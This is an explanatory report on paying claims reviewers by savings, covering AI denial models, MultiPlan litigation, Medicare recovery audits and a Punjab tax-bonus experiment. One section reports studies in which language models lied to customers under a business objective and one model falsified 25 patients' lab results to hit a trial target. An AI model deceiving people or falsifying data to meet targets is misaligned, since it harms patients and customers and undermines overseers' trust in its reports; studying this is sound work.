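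Suppose that 500 past requests for a spinal injection all met the rules, but none included a note from a physical therapist, which the rules did not require. Reviewers denied 400 of them anyway. Doctors appealed 40 of the denials and won every time. With those 40 corrected, the data contains 140 approvals and 360 denials. A model trained on it gives the next such request a 28 percent chance of approval, even though the request meets the rules.

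The usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Engineers normally test a model on past cases kept out of its training. If those cases have the same mix, a model that flags all of these requests for denial matches 72 percent of the labels, while a model that correctly approves them all matches only 28 percent. An engineer who chooses the model with the higher score would therefore choose the one that repeats the old mistake.

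The mistake can then reinforce itself. Because these requests get low scores, they go to people, who deny some of them, and the new denials become labels for the next version of the model. Doctors may also stop submitting such requests. EviCore told Vermont's Medicaid program in 2019 that cardiology requests had fallen by 38 percent in a little more than a year. An EviCore executive has said such declines happen because doctors make fewer inappropriate requests when they know someone is watching, while doctors blame the difficulty of fighting the company. In either case, the model can't learn from requests that doctors never send.

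A vendor paid a share of savings has a reason not to correct the labels used to train its model. To correct them, it would have to pay clinicians to decide a random sample of old cases again, and training on the wrong denials they found would lead the model to produce fewer billable denials.

*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of legal and medical texts for training such systems, suggests that a better target is to predict whether an appeal deserves to succeed under law or policy. Regulators could use such a model to sort appeals or audit decisions. But if engineers trained it only on past appeals, it would learn little about patients who gave up without appealing. No published study seems to have measured how many wrong denials insurers' models have learned from.

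### The instructions given to a language model

A vendor can change a language model's behavior without retraining it by editing the written instructions that accompany every case. For example, the vendor might add a sentence saying that the client is worried about unnecessary spending. No one seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 comparing a model's coverage decisions on the same claims with and without such a sentence.

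Two studies had models act as reviewers, but neither compared different instructions. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested six models on South Korea's rules for paying for cancer drugs and gave all of them the same standard instructions. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o that it worked for an insurer with limited resources, and it sometimes justified the skin graft as "more cost-effective for the insurance company". That suggests the model was weighing the insurer's costs, but because every run had the same instructions, it is unclear how much they changed the decisions.

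The closest evidence on profit comes from customer service. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models in eight settings, including health insurance claims. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the company owed the customer. They gave it a private business objective that favored withholding the money, without telling it to lie, and had it talk to a simulated customer. In a separate condition, they told it to deny the claim and give a false explanation.

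The table shows how often some of the models made false claims to the least trusting customers.

| Model | Business objective only | Told to deny and mislead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

Across all 18 models, the business objective alone led to false claims in about a quarter of conversations. Outside debt collection, most lies in the two conditions involved an invented policy, which is similar to a reviewer citing a coverage rule that does not exist. Still, the experiment measured what models said to customers, and a model that reads medical records and returns a decision might behave differently. Health insurance was also only one of the eight settings behind these averages.

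The results also suggest that a vendor's choice of model matters as much as its wording. With the same business objective, switching from GLM-5.2 to DeepSeek V4 Pro raised the rate of false claims from zero to 53 percent. The researchers found no significant increase in lying when they trained a few models to favor the company, but these experiments were small.

Performance targets can have similar effects. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on office tasks in which honest work would miss a target. Individual models broke the rules in 0 to 62.8 percent of runs. In one task, a model had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30, so it rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others to make them qualify. Small changes in context made a large difference. Models manipulated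 data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5 percent of runs in a similar task for a grant renewal. The scenarios were artificial, and other language models judged the results without human checks.

Two medical experiments changed the instructions more directly. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) told models which kind of error was worse when classifying patients as high or low risk. This slightly shifted the pattern of errors in two larger models. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) found a larger effect from changing the answer options for opioid prescribing decisions. One model's accuracy fell by 0.325, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the patients' medical details were identical. Supplying clinical guidelines did not by itself remove the effect. A vendor could therefore shift decisions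 without mentioning money by adding an option such as "approve in part".

### The price an algorithm recommends

Once an insurer has accepted that care is covered, some vendors decide how much it should pay. When a patient sees a doctor outside the insurer's network, the doctor and the insurer have no agreed price. MultiPlan, which renamed itself Claritev in 2025, uses an algorithm to recommend one. The New York Times reported in 2024 that employers who fund their workers' health plans paid fees to both MultiPlan and the insurers, based on the gap between the doctor's bill and the lower price.

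Suppose the doctor bills $10,000, the algorithm recommends $4,000, and the insurer and vendor together charge 30 percent of the difference. The fee is $1,800, and the employer pays $5,800 in total. If the vendor lowers its recommendation to $3,000, the fee rises to $2,100 and the employer's total falls to $5,100. The employer, the insurer and the vendor all gain. The doctor receives $1,000 less and may try to collect that amount from the patient.

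The bill is also a poor baseline for measuring savings. If the doctor charges $20,000 for the same care and the recommended price stays at $4,000, the fee rises to $4,800. The employer then pays $8,800 in total, which is $3,000 more than before.

Doctors and hospitals have sued over the prices. The plaintiffs say Cigna and Aetna began moving to MultiPlan's service in 2015 and UnitedHealth followed in 2016, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA). APTA (2025), a physical therapists' association that joined the lawsuit, says MultiPlan handles more than 80 percent of commercial out-of-network claims. The plaintiffs allege that MultiPlan pooled confidential data from about 700 health plans and so let competing insurers hold down payments together. MultiPlan denies wrongdoing (Becker's, *What to know about MultiPlan's litigation saga*).

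In June 2025, Judge Matthew Kennelly in Illinois refused to dismiss the main case, which also names Aetna, Cigna and UnitedHealth (King & Spalding, *MultiPlan Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Survive Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He reasoned that the service could amount to price-fixing if the allegations were true, but cautioned that the ruling did not establish that they were (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

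Courts have ruled for both sides in 2026. In February, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a separate lawsuit by a group of anesthesiologists. Bloomberg Law's *MultiPlan, UnitedHealth Beat Appeal Over Reimbursement Rates* (2026) quotes the court as saying that low payments may injure doctors but that this "is not an antitrust injury". In June, Judge Kennelly refused to let the defendants in the Illinois case argue that the plaintiffs had inflated their own bills, according to *MultiPlan Litigation Update June 2026* (2026) by the Colorado Medical Society, one of the plaintiffs. *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"* (Romero, 2026) reports that a new complaint in July accused MultiPlan and about two dozen insurers and plan administrators of suppressing payments. Zelis, another pricing company, faces similar claims and says they have no merit.

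These lawsuits depend on whether insurers coordinated their prices. In the New York case, the court treated MultiPlan and UnitedHealthcare as a vendor and its customer, and held that working together to lower payments is not inherently unlawful, according to *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), a filing in the Zelis case. A ruling for either side therefore might not settle whether a fee that grows as the price falls leads a vendor to recommend prices that are too low.

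### One change, every case

Human reviewers can also be too strict, and a company can push them to be stricter. But a manager who wants 200 nurses and doctors to deny more has to persuade or pressure each of them. Some will resist, and some will quit, as Gail Miller did. With software, one person can change a number or a sentence, and the change applies to every later request.

Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so a patient has some chance of getting a different answer on a second try. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 25 physicians and 12 language models to 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option. The models answered each question ten times, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer every time in at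 least half of the dilemmas. The dilemmas were about medical values rather than insurance coverage, but an equally consistent coverage model would give a resubmitted request the same answer unless the doctor added something new.

A doctor who receives a denial letter sees the reason for the denial but not the score, the threshold or the instructions. According to the former employees, even EviCore's clients did not always know when it had changed its settings. Denial rates are not a reliable way to detect such changes. In Vermont, EviCore's denials of cardiac imaging ranged from almost 15 percent of requests in one three-month period to 6.1 percent in another. A change in the threshold could explain the difference, but so could a change in what doctors requested. An outsider cannot tell which without the vendor's records of changes to its models.

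Because software is consistent, an auditor allowed to test it could run the same 1,000 requests through the system before and after a change and count the decisions that differed. The comparison would be much less reliable with human reviewers, who vary from day to day and may remember a case.

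## What did contingency-fee audits of Medicare claims achieve, and what went wrong?

Private vendors rarely show outsiders how they review claims, but Medicare's recovery audit contractors, or RACs, have left a long public record. RACs audit bills that traditional Medicare has already paid, and they earn a percentage of the payment errors they correct. They saved Medicare far more than it paid them, but they also issued so many disputed denials that the appeals system fell years behind.

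### How the auditors work

Congress ordered a trial of contingency-fee audits in 2003, and CMS ran it in six states from March 2005 to March 2008. CMS says the trial led to several features of the permanent program, including a separate contractor that checks the auditors' work. GAO's *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting* (2010) found that CMS was still weak at fixing the problems that caused improper payments.

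CMS took the program national in 2009 and 2010 and gave each of four companies its own region. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2023), an economic study of the program, reports that each company uses its own algorithm to flag bills and has a nurse or medical coder check them, as in the Performant audits described earlier. That person reads the patient's records in 95 percent of audits of hospital stays. In the other 5 percent, the company decides from the claims data alone.

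If the auditor finds an overpayment, the hospital has to return the money but pays no penalty. The auditor keeps between 9 and 12.5 percent of whatever Medicare still holds after appeals. It also earns a percentage when it finds that Medicare paid too little, so it has some reason to look for both kinds of error. But in fiscal year 2024, auditors identified $486.64 million in overpayments and only $36.68 million in underpayments, according to CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025). That gap doesn't prove bias, because hospitals have their own reasons to avoid billing too little.

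In 2011, 57 percent of the auditors' manual reviews found no error, 37 percent found an overpayment and 6 percent found an underpayment. Hospitals reported a similar result in the American Hospital Association's survey *Exploring the Impact of the RAC Program on Hospitals Nationwide* (2015), with no overpayment in 55 percent of reviewed records. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the earlier calculation, in which a vendor that faces few successful appeals profits by denying every request. Professional standards, CMS's checks and the expectation of appeals could each explain the auditors' restraint, but nobody seems to have separated their effects. The figures also mean that more than half of the records hospitals copied and sent yielded no overpayment.

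The fee steers auditors toward expensive bills. In the hospital survey, the average denial after a manual review was worth $5,613, which would earn an auditor $505 to $702. Only 37 percent of manual reviews ended in a denial, so the average review would earn roughly $190 to $260 before appeals, excluding fees for underpayments. Denials that software issued without a manual review averaged $851 and would earn about $77 to $106 each.

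### The move into short hospital stays

In 2011, CMS began letting the auditors question whether a patient had needed to be admitted. Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, based largely on the diagnosis rather than the length of the stay, so a stay of one or two days can be very profitable.

The usual alternative to an inpatient stay is observation, in which the patient stays at the hospital for tests while a doctor decides whether to admit them. The hospital bills this as outpatient care. According to Shi's online appendix, patients often can't tell the two apart, and the two probably cost the hospital about the same, yet Medicare pays two to three times as much for the inpatient stay. CMS could have paid less for short inpatient stays instead of auditing them, but policymakers feared that hospitals would then keep patients longer.

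When an auditor decided that a short stay should not have been an inpatient stay, it usually reclaimed everything Medicare had paid the hospital for it. This could happen even if the auditor agreed that the patient had needed some hospital care.

Audits rose by 537 percent between 2010 and 2012, and the money reclaimed from hospitals rose from $229 million to $3.15 billion. At the peak, the auditors examined 4 percent of all Medicare admissions and reclaimed about $1 million a year from the average hospital, or 3 percent of its Medicare inpatient revenue. Inpatient bills accounted for more than 94 percent of the overpayments the auditors identified in fiscal year 2013, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

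CMS had good reason to suspect waste in these stays. But whether a patient with chest pain should be an inpatient or under observation depends on medical judgment, and according to Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, paying for one measurable result is most dangerous for decisions like this.

### Hospitals on either side of a border

Shi's study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024, used the borders between the four audit regions to measure how hospitals responded. Comparing heavily audited hospitals with others would have been misleading, because the auditors chose hospitals whose bills looked suspicious. Hospitals a short drive apart, however, could face very different auditors. In 2011 the auditor in the West examined 3.3 percent of admissions at the average hospital, and the auditor in the South examined 1.4 percent. One Oklahoma hospital had an audit rate of 1.44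 percent, while its neighbors across the border in Kansas averaged 5.42 percent.

The study compared 510 hospitals within 100 miles of a border to their neighbors on the other side, before and after 2011. Shi measured how aggressive each auditor was by its audit rate at other hospitals in the same state, so that an auditor's particular interest in one hospital could not distort the result.

Hospitals admitted 1.9 percent fewer Medicare patients by 2012 for each additional percentage point of admissions that an auditor examined in 2011. Short stays fell by 4.6 percent, while the fall in longer stays was too small to distinguish from chance. Admissions also fell more for the diagnoses in which a separate Medicare program that didn't involve the auditors had found the most payment errors, which suggests that hospitals cut admissions roughly where there was the most waste.

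The table shows the dollar amounts per hospital, through 2015, for each additional percentage point. The columns differ because Medicare later settled with hospitals and refunded part of what the auditors had reclaimed.

| | If Medicare refunded 68% of reclaimed payments | If it refunded nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fees to auditors | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Reclaimed payments that Medicare kept | $232,000 | $721,000 |
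| Total savings, with deterrence | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |
| Hospitals' costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

Deterrence is worth about $1.85 million in both columns. Most of the benefit therefore came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and the auditors earned nothing for those. Judging the auditors by recoveries alone, as policymakers did at the time, leaves out most of this benefit.

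The return of $24 to $29 per dollar somewhat overstates the program's benefit because it counts only the auditors' fees and omits the cost of the judges and contractors who heard the appeals. Hospitals also spent about $455,000 each on compliance for every additional percentage point. Adding that to the fees lowers the return to between $3.80 and $4.70 per dollar, which is still high. Much of the saving was money transferred from hospitals to Medicare rather than a reduction in the care the country had to provide.

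Admissions stayed below their old level after the audits slowed in 2014, but the estimates for 2014 and 2015 are too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the audits had no effect on total admissions in those years. The evidence for a lasting fall in short stays is stronger. Shi's estimate that the program saved Medicare $9.28 billion between 2011 and 2015 depends on strong assumptions because it extends the results from the border hospitals to all other hospitals in the country.

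Hospitals seem to have responded partly by getting better at deciding whom to admit. Those with more audits were more likely to install software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's coverage rules while the doctor is still deciding. Their administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent in 2011 and then returned to normal, which looks more like a one-time investment than ongoing paperwork. The full drop in admissions took about two years. Spending usually drops much faster when the government cracks down on fraud, so Shi infers that many of the unneeded admissions had been mistakes rather than fraud.

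None of this shows that the auditors had to be paid a percentage. All four were, so the study can compare more auditing with less but can't compare ways of paying auditors. The companies bid for their percentages separately, and the more aggressive ones may have negotiated higher fees. They also came from different industries, with a debt collector in the Northeast and a health data company in the South, which could explain the difference just as well.

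A contingency fee also gives an auditor no reason to help prevent errors, because each unneeded admission a hospital avoids is one fewer bill that could earn the auditor a fee. The auditor has little reason to report suspected fraud either, since a referral doesn't by itself recover any money. The auditors referred only six cases of potential fraud to CMS in fiscal years 2010 and 2011, and CMS acted on none of them, according to *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractors and CMS's Actions To Address Improper Payments*, a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

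### Patients who arrived around midnight

Fewer admissions are an improvement only if the patients didn't need to be admitted. Shi tested this using a rule that CMS introduced in 2013. Under the rule, auditors could no longer question whether a stay was necessary if the patient's time in the hospital, counted from arrival at the emergency department, crossed two midnights.

The rule made the risk of an audit depend on when the patient arrived. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. on Monday reaches a second midnight after 25 hours, but one who arrives at 1 a.m. on Tuesday needs 47 hours. Admitting the later patient therefore carried a higher audit risk, though arriving two hours later has little to do with how sick someone is. Using data from before and after the rule took effect, Shi compared Florida Medicare patients who came to an emergency department in the three hours before midnight with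 those who came in the three hours after.

Hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the after-midnight patients and 0.7 points more likely to place them under observation. The share they sent home did not change. The effect was largest for patients of middling severity, whose chance of admission fell by as much as 25 percent. Even in that group, Shi found no increase in visits to any Florida hospital over the next 30 days.

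Return visits are a sensible measure of one kind of harm, because a patient sent home with an unrecognized dangerous condition will often come back sicker. But about 29 percent of the patients studied returned within 30 days anyway, so a small number of harmed patients could be hard to detect. Return visits also miss patients who die at home, and the Florida data do not record those deaths. In a separate analysis of Medicare claims, Shi found no increase in deaths within 30 days of an emergency visit, but treats that result as only suggestive because the claims identify emergency visits inconsistently. Neither measure would detect pain, a slower recovery or a larger bill.

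Planned admissions also fell for the diagnoses with the most payment errors, and the Florida comparison cannot show what happened to those patients. Shi argues that emergency patients are generally sicker, so any harm should appear among them first. That is plausible, but patients who do not get a planned operation may be harmed slowly and without an emergency visit.

The finding is hardest to apply to prior authorization. Patients in Florida who arrived after midnight mostly received one kind of hospital stay instead of another, and the two were nearly identical for the patient. But if a reviewer wrongly refuses a spinal injection or a heart scan, the patient may get nothing at all. Shi's evidence is therefore reassuring about audits that change how a hospital classifies a stay, but it provides little information about denials that stop treatment.

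### How often did hospitals win their appeals?

Hospitals and the government published very different figures on appeals. The inspector general examined about 1.07 million claims in which auditors had found overpayments in fiscal years 2010 and 2011. *OIG*, a Becker's Hospital Review article, reports that providers appealed 6 percent of these claims and won 44 percent of those appeals. By the end of 2014, hospitals in the association's survey had appealed 45 percent of their denials and reported winning 69 percent of the appeals.

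The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures. It shows denials overturned on appeal as a share of all denials, including those that nobody appealed.

| Source and period | Denials appealed | Appeals won | All denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, 2010–11 | 6% | 44% | About 3% |
| CMS, 2013 | 30.7% | 18.1% or 30.3% | About 9% |
| American Hospital Association, to end of 2014 | 45% | 69% of those decided | About 15% |

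The appeal success rate in CMS's 2013 report depends on whether claims or appeals are counted, because a hospital can appeal the same claim several times. Providers appealed 500,629 claims and won 151,645, or 30.3 percent. CMS reported 18.1 percent, which implies a total of about 838,000 appeals, so it must have counted many claims more than once.

For 2011, CMS reported that providers had won 43.4 percent of appealed claims, while the hospital survey put the figure at 75 percent. According to *CMS*, another Becker's Hospital Review article, the agency counted only claims from that fiscal year whose appeals had begun before the year ended. The hospital figures accumulated over several years. At the end of 2014, 52 percent of the survey's appeals were still waiting for a decision. If hospitals won those at the same rate as the ones already decided, appeals would overturn about 31 percent of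 all their denials.

The groups also differ. The inspector general's figures covered every kind of provider in years when the audits of short stays had barely started. The association collected its data from hospitals that chose to take part, and those with many disputes may have been keener to join. The success rate it reported may also be off because some hospitals withdrew appeals to bill for the stay again as outpatient care. However, Clark (2015) reported in *Appeals of Denied Medicare Claims Mean High Costs for Hospitals* that CMS's figures leave out denials that auditors reversed before a formal appeal. In the survey, 37 percent of hospitals had won at least one such reversal.

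Hospitals' success also depended heavily on how far they appealed. At the first level of appeal, hospitals won 83 percent of their cases against the auditors in 2009 but only 11 percent in 2012, according to AAPC, a trade association for medical coders. The third level is a hearing before an administrative law judge. In *Medicare Mismanagement*, Ritchie (2014) testified to Congress for the inspector general's office that these judges decided fully for the hospital in 72 percent of hospital appeals in 2010. That figure includes appeals unrelated to the recovery auditors.

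The judges' rulings were an unreliable test of whether a denial was wrong, so some overturned denials may have been correct. Ritchie found that the judges read Medicare's policies less strictly than reviewers at the second level of appeal and relied more on the patient's own doctor. Among 66 judges, the share of cases decided fully for the provider ranged from 18 to 85 percent. CMS took part in 10 percent of the hearings, and hospitals won less often when it did. Some hospitals appealed every denial because appealing cost little and they would probably win.

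Some denials that nobody appealed may also have been wrong, since a hospital might sensibly write off $851 instead of paying staff to fight for it. The true share of wrong denials could therefore be above or below any figure in the table. An independent review of a random sample of denials would be a much better guide than the appeals hospitals chose to file.

The auditors had little reason to become more selective as they lost more cases. Clark described research in which three of the companies kept auditing more claims while hospitals won more reversals. This fits the earlier calculation, because an auditor that loses an appeal gives up its fee and the cost of its work, while the hospital has spent money on the appeal and waited years for its payment.

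### The backlog, the settlement and the pause

The number of appeals reaching the judges rose by 500 percent between 2011 and 2013, and by mid-2014 about 800,000 were waiting. The law gives a judge 90 days to decide, but hospitals in the survey reported that judges had missed this deadline for more than 72 percent of the claims appealed to them. The recovery audits caused a large part of this backlog, though not all of it. Hospitals also filed lawsuits and, according to Shi, coordinated their appeals to overwhelm the process.

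In August 2014, CMS offered to pay hospitals 68 percent of the value of each denied inpatient claim under appeal if they dropped all their appeals. Hospitals gave up almost 350,000 appeals for about $1.5 billion. A hospital that expected to win 69 percent of its cases would collect almost as much by settling as by waiting for judges to rule.

The settlement cleared a large part of the backlog without determining which denials were correct, and hospitals got the same 68 percent either way. Shi's calculation assumes that the auditors had already received their fees and that Medicare did not get them back. On an average denial of $5,613, Medicare would then have returned $3,817 and kept $1,796, less the $505 to $702 it had already paid the auditor. A rule that takes back the fee when an appeal overturns a denial gives weak protection if the buyer settles before the appeal is decided.

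By then CMS had stopped almost all the audits. It announced the pause in early 2014 and planned to restart later that year, but audits of inpatient stays did not resume until the last quarter of 2015. Medicare's ordinary claims contractors took over some of the reviewing in the meantime.

### What changed in the contracts

CMS announced changes to the program in 2015 and wrote them into the next round of contracts, which it awarded in October 2016, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS awards new Medicare RAC contracts* and the law firm Bricker Graydon's *CMS awards next round of RAC contracts*. The public record shows changes of three kinds:

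- **Fees:** The auditor now has to wait for its fee until a finding has passed the second level of appeal, as Healthcare Dive reported. It must return the fee if the hospital wins at any later level.
- **Volume:** CMS limits how many claims the auditors can review. Shi describes them as much more constrained after the pause than before it.
- **Accuracy:** The inspector general had criticized CMS for judging the auditors without measuring key parts of their work. CMS replied that it had added measures of accuracy. It also uses an independent contractor, site visits and checks of individual claims.

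Delaying the fee until after the second level of appeal changes the auditor's incentives only a little. An auditor that expects to keep 90 percent of its fees will still keep 90 percent, but it has to cover its costs while it waits, which makes weak cases slightly less attractive. In 2010, the second level decided fully for the provider in only 20 percent of all Medicare appeals, while the judges at the third level did so in 56 percent. Many of the denials that hospitals eventually overturn would therefore still earn the auditor a fee first, so the duty to return that fee matters more than the delay.

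A limit on how many bills an auditor can review forces it to choose them carefully, because each pointless review uses up a chance to earn a fee. It may choose the bills most likely to be wrong, which is what CMS wants, or the most expensive ones.

There is little evidence on whether the new terms made auditors' decisions more accurate. HFMA (2018) reported that the overturn rate for inpatient and other hospital claims under Part A rose from 22 percent in 2015 to 38 percent in 2016. Most of those appeals probably concerned audits from before the new contracts, because appeals were taking several years and the contracts began only at the end of October 2016. No published study seems to separate the effect of the new payment terms from the effect of auditing less.

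The drop in volume is much clearer. The auditors recovered about $474 million in 2016, of which only $214 million reached Medicare's trust funds. In fiscal year 2024 they recovered $382 million, roughly an eighth of what they reclaimed from hospitals in 2012. Most of the 2024 money came from outpatient bills rather than the short inpatient stays that had caused the conflict. CMS says recoveries rose that year partly because it had raised the limits on how many claims the auditors could review.

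### The program in 2026

Recovery audits are now a small part of how Medicare checks its payments. The $382 million is a little over 1 percent of the improper payments that CMS estimated for traditional Medicare in 2025. CMS still measures the program's savings by what the auditors recover, minus underpayments and overturned findings, so it does not count the deterrence that made up most of the benefit in Shi's study.

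Cotiviti now does most of the auditing. In April 2025, CMS awarded it the contracts for three of the five current regions, according to the agency's *Medicare Fee for Service Recovery Audit Program* page. Performant previously held the contract for one of those regions and still handles administration and appeals there. Having fewer companies will make it harder to repeat Shi's comparison of hospitals under different auditors.

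Contingency fees have not attracted auditors everywhere. The law also calls for recovery audits of Medicare Advantage, but CMS says vendors did not find the work worthwhile because the payment system is different, the range of possible errors is narrow and appeals have no time limit. CMS has other contractors check those plans instead. Only 16 states run Medicaid recovery audit programs, while 34 states and the District of Columbia have exemptions. Colorado, Hawaii and West Virginia are allowed to pay auditors a higher percentage than the usual limit, which CMS says can help states attract a contractor.

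The *Medicare Payment Integrity Enhancement Act of 2026*, a House bill, would expand the auditors' role by letting CMS hire them to review claims before Medicare pays. Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, dates both the bill and its latest listed action, referral to two committees, to May 13, 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if it hasn't become law. Reviewing claims before payment would spare hospitals from returning money years after they treated a patient, but they would have to wait for payment during the review.

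## Do reviewers paid by results decide differently from reviewers on a flat fee?

Every recovery auditor in Shi's study earned a percentage, so the study could not show what difference the fee made. WISeR has the same limitation because all its vendors work on the same terms. Isolating the fee's effect requires comparing reviewers who do the same job under the same rules but are paid differently. The best such experiment comes from tax collection. Medicare and the British tax authority offer cases closer to claims review, but their reviewers differed in much more than pay.

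### Tax inspectors in Punjab

The Pakistani province of Punjab taxes urban property by a formula based on size, location and use. In each tax area, an inspector, a clerk and a constable decide the tax on every property. A rented home is taxed about ten times as much as one whose owner lives in it, so an inspector can greatly reduce a bill by recording the wrong use, often in return for a bribe.

In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016) tested performance pay across all 482 of the province's tax areas. Over two years, public lotteries assigned 218 areas, with about 550 officials, to one of three schemes that paid bonuses on top of salary.

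Under the "revenue" scheme, the three officials shared 20 to 40 percent of the revenue they collected above a benchmark based on their area's past revenue. The "revenue plus" scheme used the same formula but also ranked teams on accuracy and taxpayer satisfaction. The top third gained about three-quarters of a salary, and the bottom third had the same amount deducted from their bonus. Under the "flexible bonus" scheme, a committee of senior officials ranked the teams on a wider set of criteria.

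The table compares each scheme with areas that had no bonus, at the end of the second year.

| | Revenue | Revenue plus | Flexible bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax collected | 14% more | 10% more | 6% more (could be chance) |
| Taxpayer satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.006 lower | 0.029 higher | 0.053 lower |
| Error in assessments (average 0.34 without a bonus) | 0.002 higher | 0.028 higher | 0.016 lower |
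| Government's return on the bonuses | 35% to 51% | 14% to 28% | −14% to 0% |

Revenue across the three schemes grew by about 41 percent over the two years, compared with 28 percent in the other areas. Part of the extra growth could have come from officials feeling watched, so in the second year Khan and colleagues added 70 areas where staff attended the same meetings and received the same progress reports as the revenue group but earned no bonus. Revenue there did not rise detectably, and the researchers estimate that feeling watched explains at most a third of the bonuses' effect. This is the clearest evidence available that paying reviewers for results changes what they decide.

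The extra money came from a small number of properties. Teams without a bonus added or revalued about 97 properties per area, and teams with a bonus added or revalued 83 more. Most of the additional properties were new to the tax rolls, but 53 percent of newly listed properties had been built before 2011, when the trial began, so the inspectors had probably known about many of them already. The inspectors also did not report working longer hours. The bonus therefore seems to have changed how they used what they knew more than how hard they searched.

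Independent surveyors measured thousands of properties and compared them with the official records. The typical property was recorded at about 19 percent below its true taxable value. Properties that inspectors had newly listed or revalued were recorded at about the right value on average, so for this group the bonus brought decisions closer to what the rules required.

Most owners paid no more tax, but owners in bonus areas reported larger and more frequent bribes. They put the yearly bribe for a property like theirs about 594 rupees (roughly $6) higher, an increase of 32 percent, though this estimate is imprecise. The survey asked about similar properties because few people would admit to paying bribes themselves.

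A simple bargaining model explains how one bonus can produce both results. Suppose an owner owes 10,000 rupees in tax. Evading it exposes the owner to penalties worth 3,000 rupees, so the owner will pay a bribe of up to 7,000. The inspector risks punishment and dislikes being dishonest, so he won't accept less than 4,000. If they split the difference, the bribe is 5,500 rupees. Now the government gives the inspector a bonus of 10 percent of any tax collected. Taking the bribe means losing a 1,000-rupee bonus, so the inspector's minimum rises to 5,000 and the bribe to 6,000.

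For each rupee evaded, let *a* be the owner's cost, *c* the inspector's cost and *r* the bonus lost. The two can strike a deal only if

a + c + r < 1.

In the example, the sum of the two costs rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so the deal still happens, but at a higher price. If the sum had started at 0.95, the same bonus would have prevented the deal, and the owner would have paid the full tax.

### Would a coverage reviewer respond in the same way?

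The trial provides some evidence that collectors who earn a bonus won't overcharge everyone. Average accuracy and satisfaction barely changed, and the researchers can rule out a change in satisfaction much larger than 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. They also checked appeals in 22 areas to see whether taxpayers were later getting their money back. Appeals concerned at most 1.5 percent of annual revenue and were no more common where officials earned a bonus.

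But Punjab was an unusually favorable place to reward tax collection. Most errors there benefited the taxpayer, so a push toward higher taxes tended to correct them. In coverage review, many requests already meet the rules, so a similar push toward denial could create errors. Tax officials also told the researchers that influential owners could have them transferred, which gave them a reason to be careful, but few patients have that power over a vendor.

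The revenue plus scheme is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a savings-based fee by adding a reward for accuracy. It raised less money than the revenue scheme, and its assessments were no more accurate and, if anything, slightly less so. However, the accuracy reward was weak. The survey covered about 12,000 properties in total, or roughly 25 of the 2,000 to 10,000 in each area, so an inspector who corrected one assessment could expect almost no effect on the team's score.

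The bonuses also went directly to the officials who made the decisions. A review vendor's fee goes to the company, whose nurses and doctors may earn the same salary whatever they decide. The fee could then affect decisions only through managers, targets and software settings, none of which the trial tested.

### Medicare contractors under different contracts

In April 2016, GAO compared the work done in 2013 and 2014 by Medicare reviewers who were paid on different terms. Four recovery auditors earned contingency fees. CMS paid the 16 regional claims contractors according to their costs, and did the same for the Supplemental Medical Review Contractor, a separate company that studies problems CMS selects. Cost-based payments don't grow with the amount denied, though they aren't quite flat fees.

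The contractors reviewed very different claims. The table covers 2013, except for the improper payments, which are from fiscal year 2012.

| Type of claim | Share of Medicare's improper payments | Share of recovery auditors' post-payment audits | Share of claims contractors' reviews | Average found per recovery audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | 28% | 87% | 7% | $3,085 |
| Doctors, laboratories and ambulances | 30% | 2% | 49% | $308 |
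| Medical equipment | 22% | 3% | 29% | $826 |
| Outpatient | 10% | 4% | 8% | $1,116 |

The recovery auditors concentrated on the claims that earned them the most. They largely ignored medical equipment, even though about 66 percent of spending on it was improper, compared with 7 percent of inpatient spending. CMS tried to attract them to equipment claims with a higher fee, generally between 14 and 17.5 percent. But even at 17.5 percent, an average equipment audit would have earned about $145 before appeals, while an average inpatient audit would have earned about $278 at 9 percent.

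The fee probably doesn't explain all of the difference in what the contractors reviewed. Inpatient stays of a day or less had an improper payment rate of 36 percent, so they were a reasonable target for any auditor. CMS had to approve each audit topic in advance, and 80 percent of the topics it approved were inpatient. The claims contractors had less freedom than the table suggests, because four of the 16 handled only equipment and CMS directed reviews there. So some of the difference came from the jobs CMS gave the contractors.

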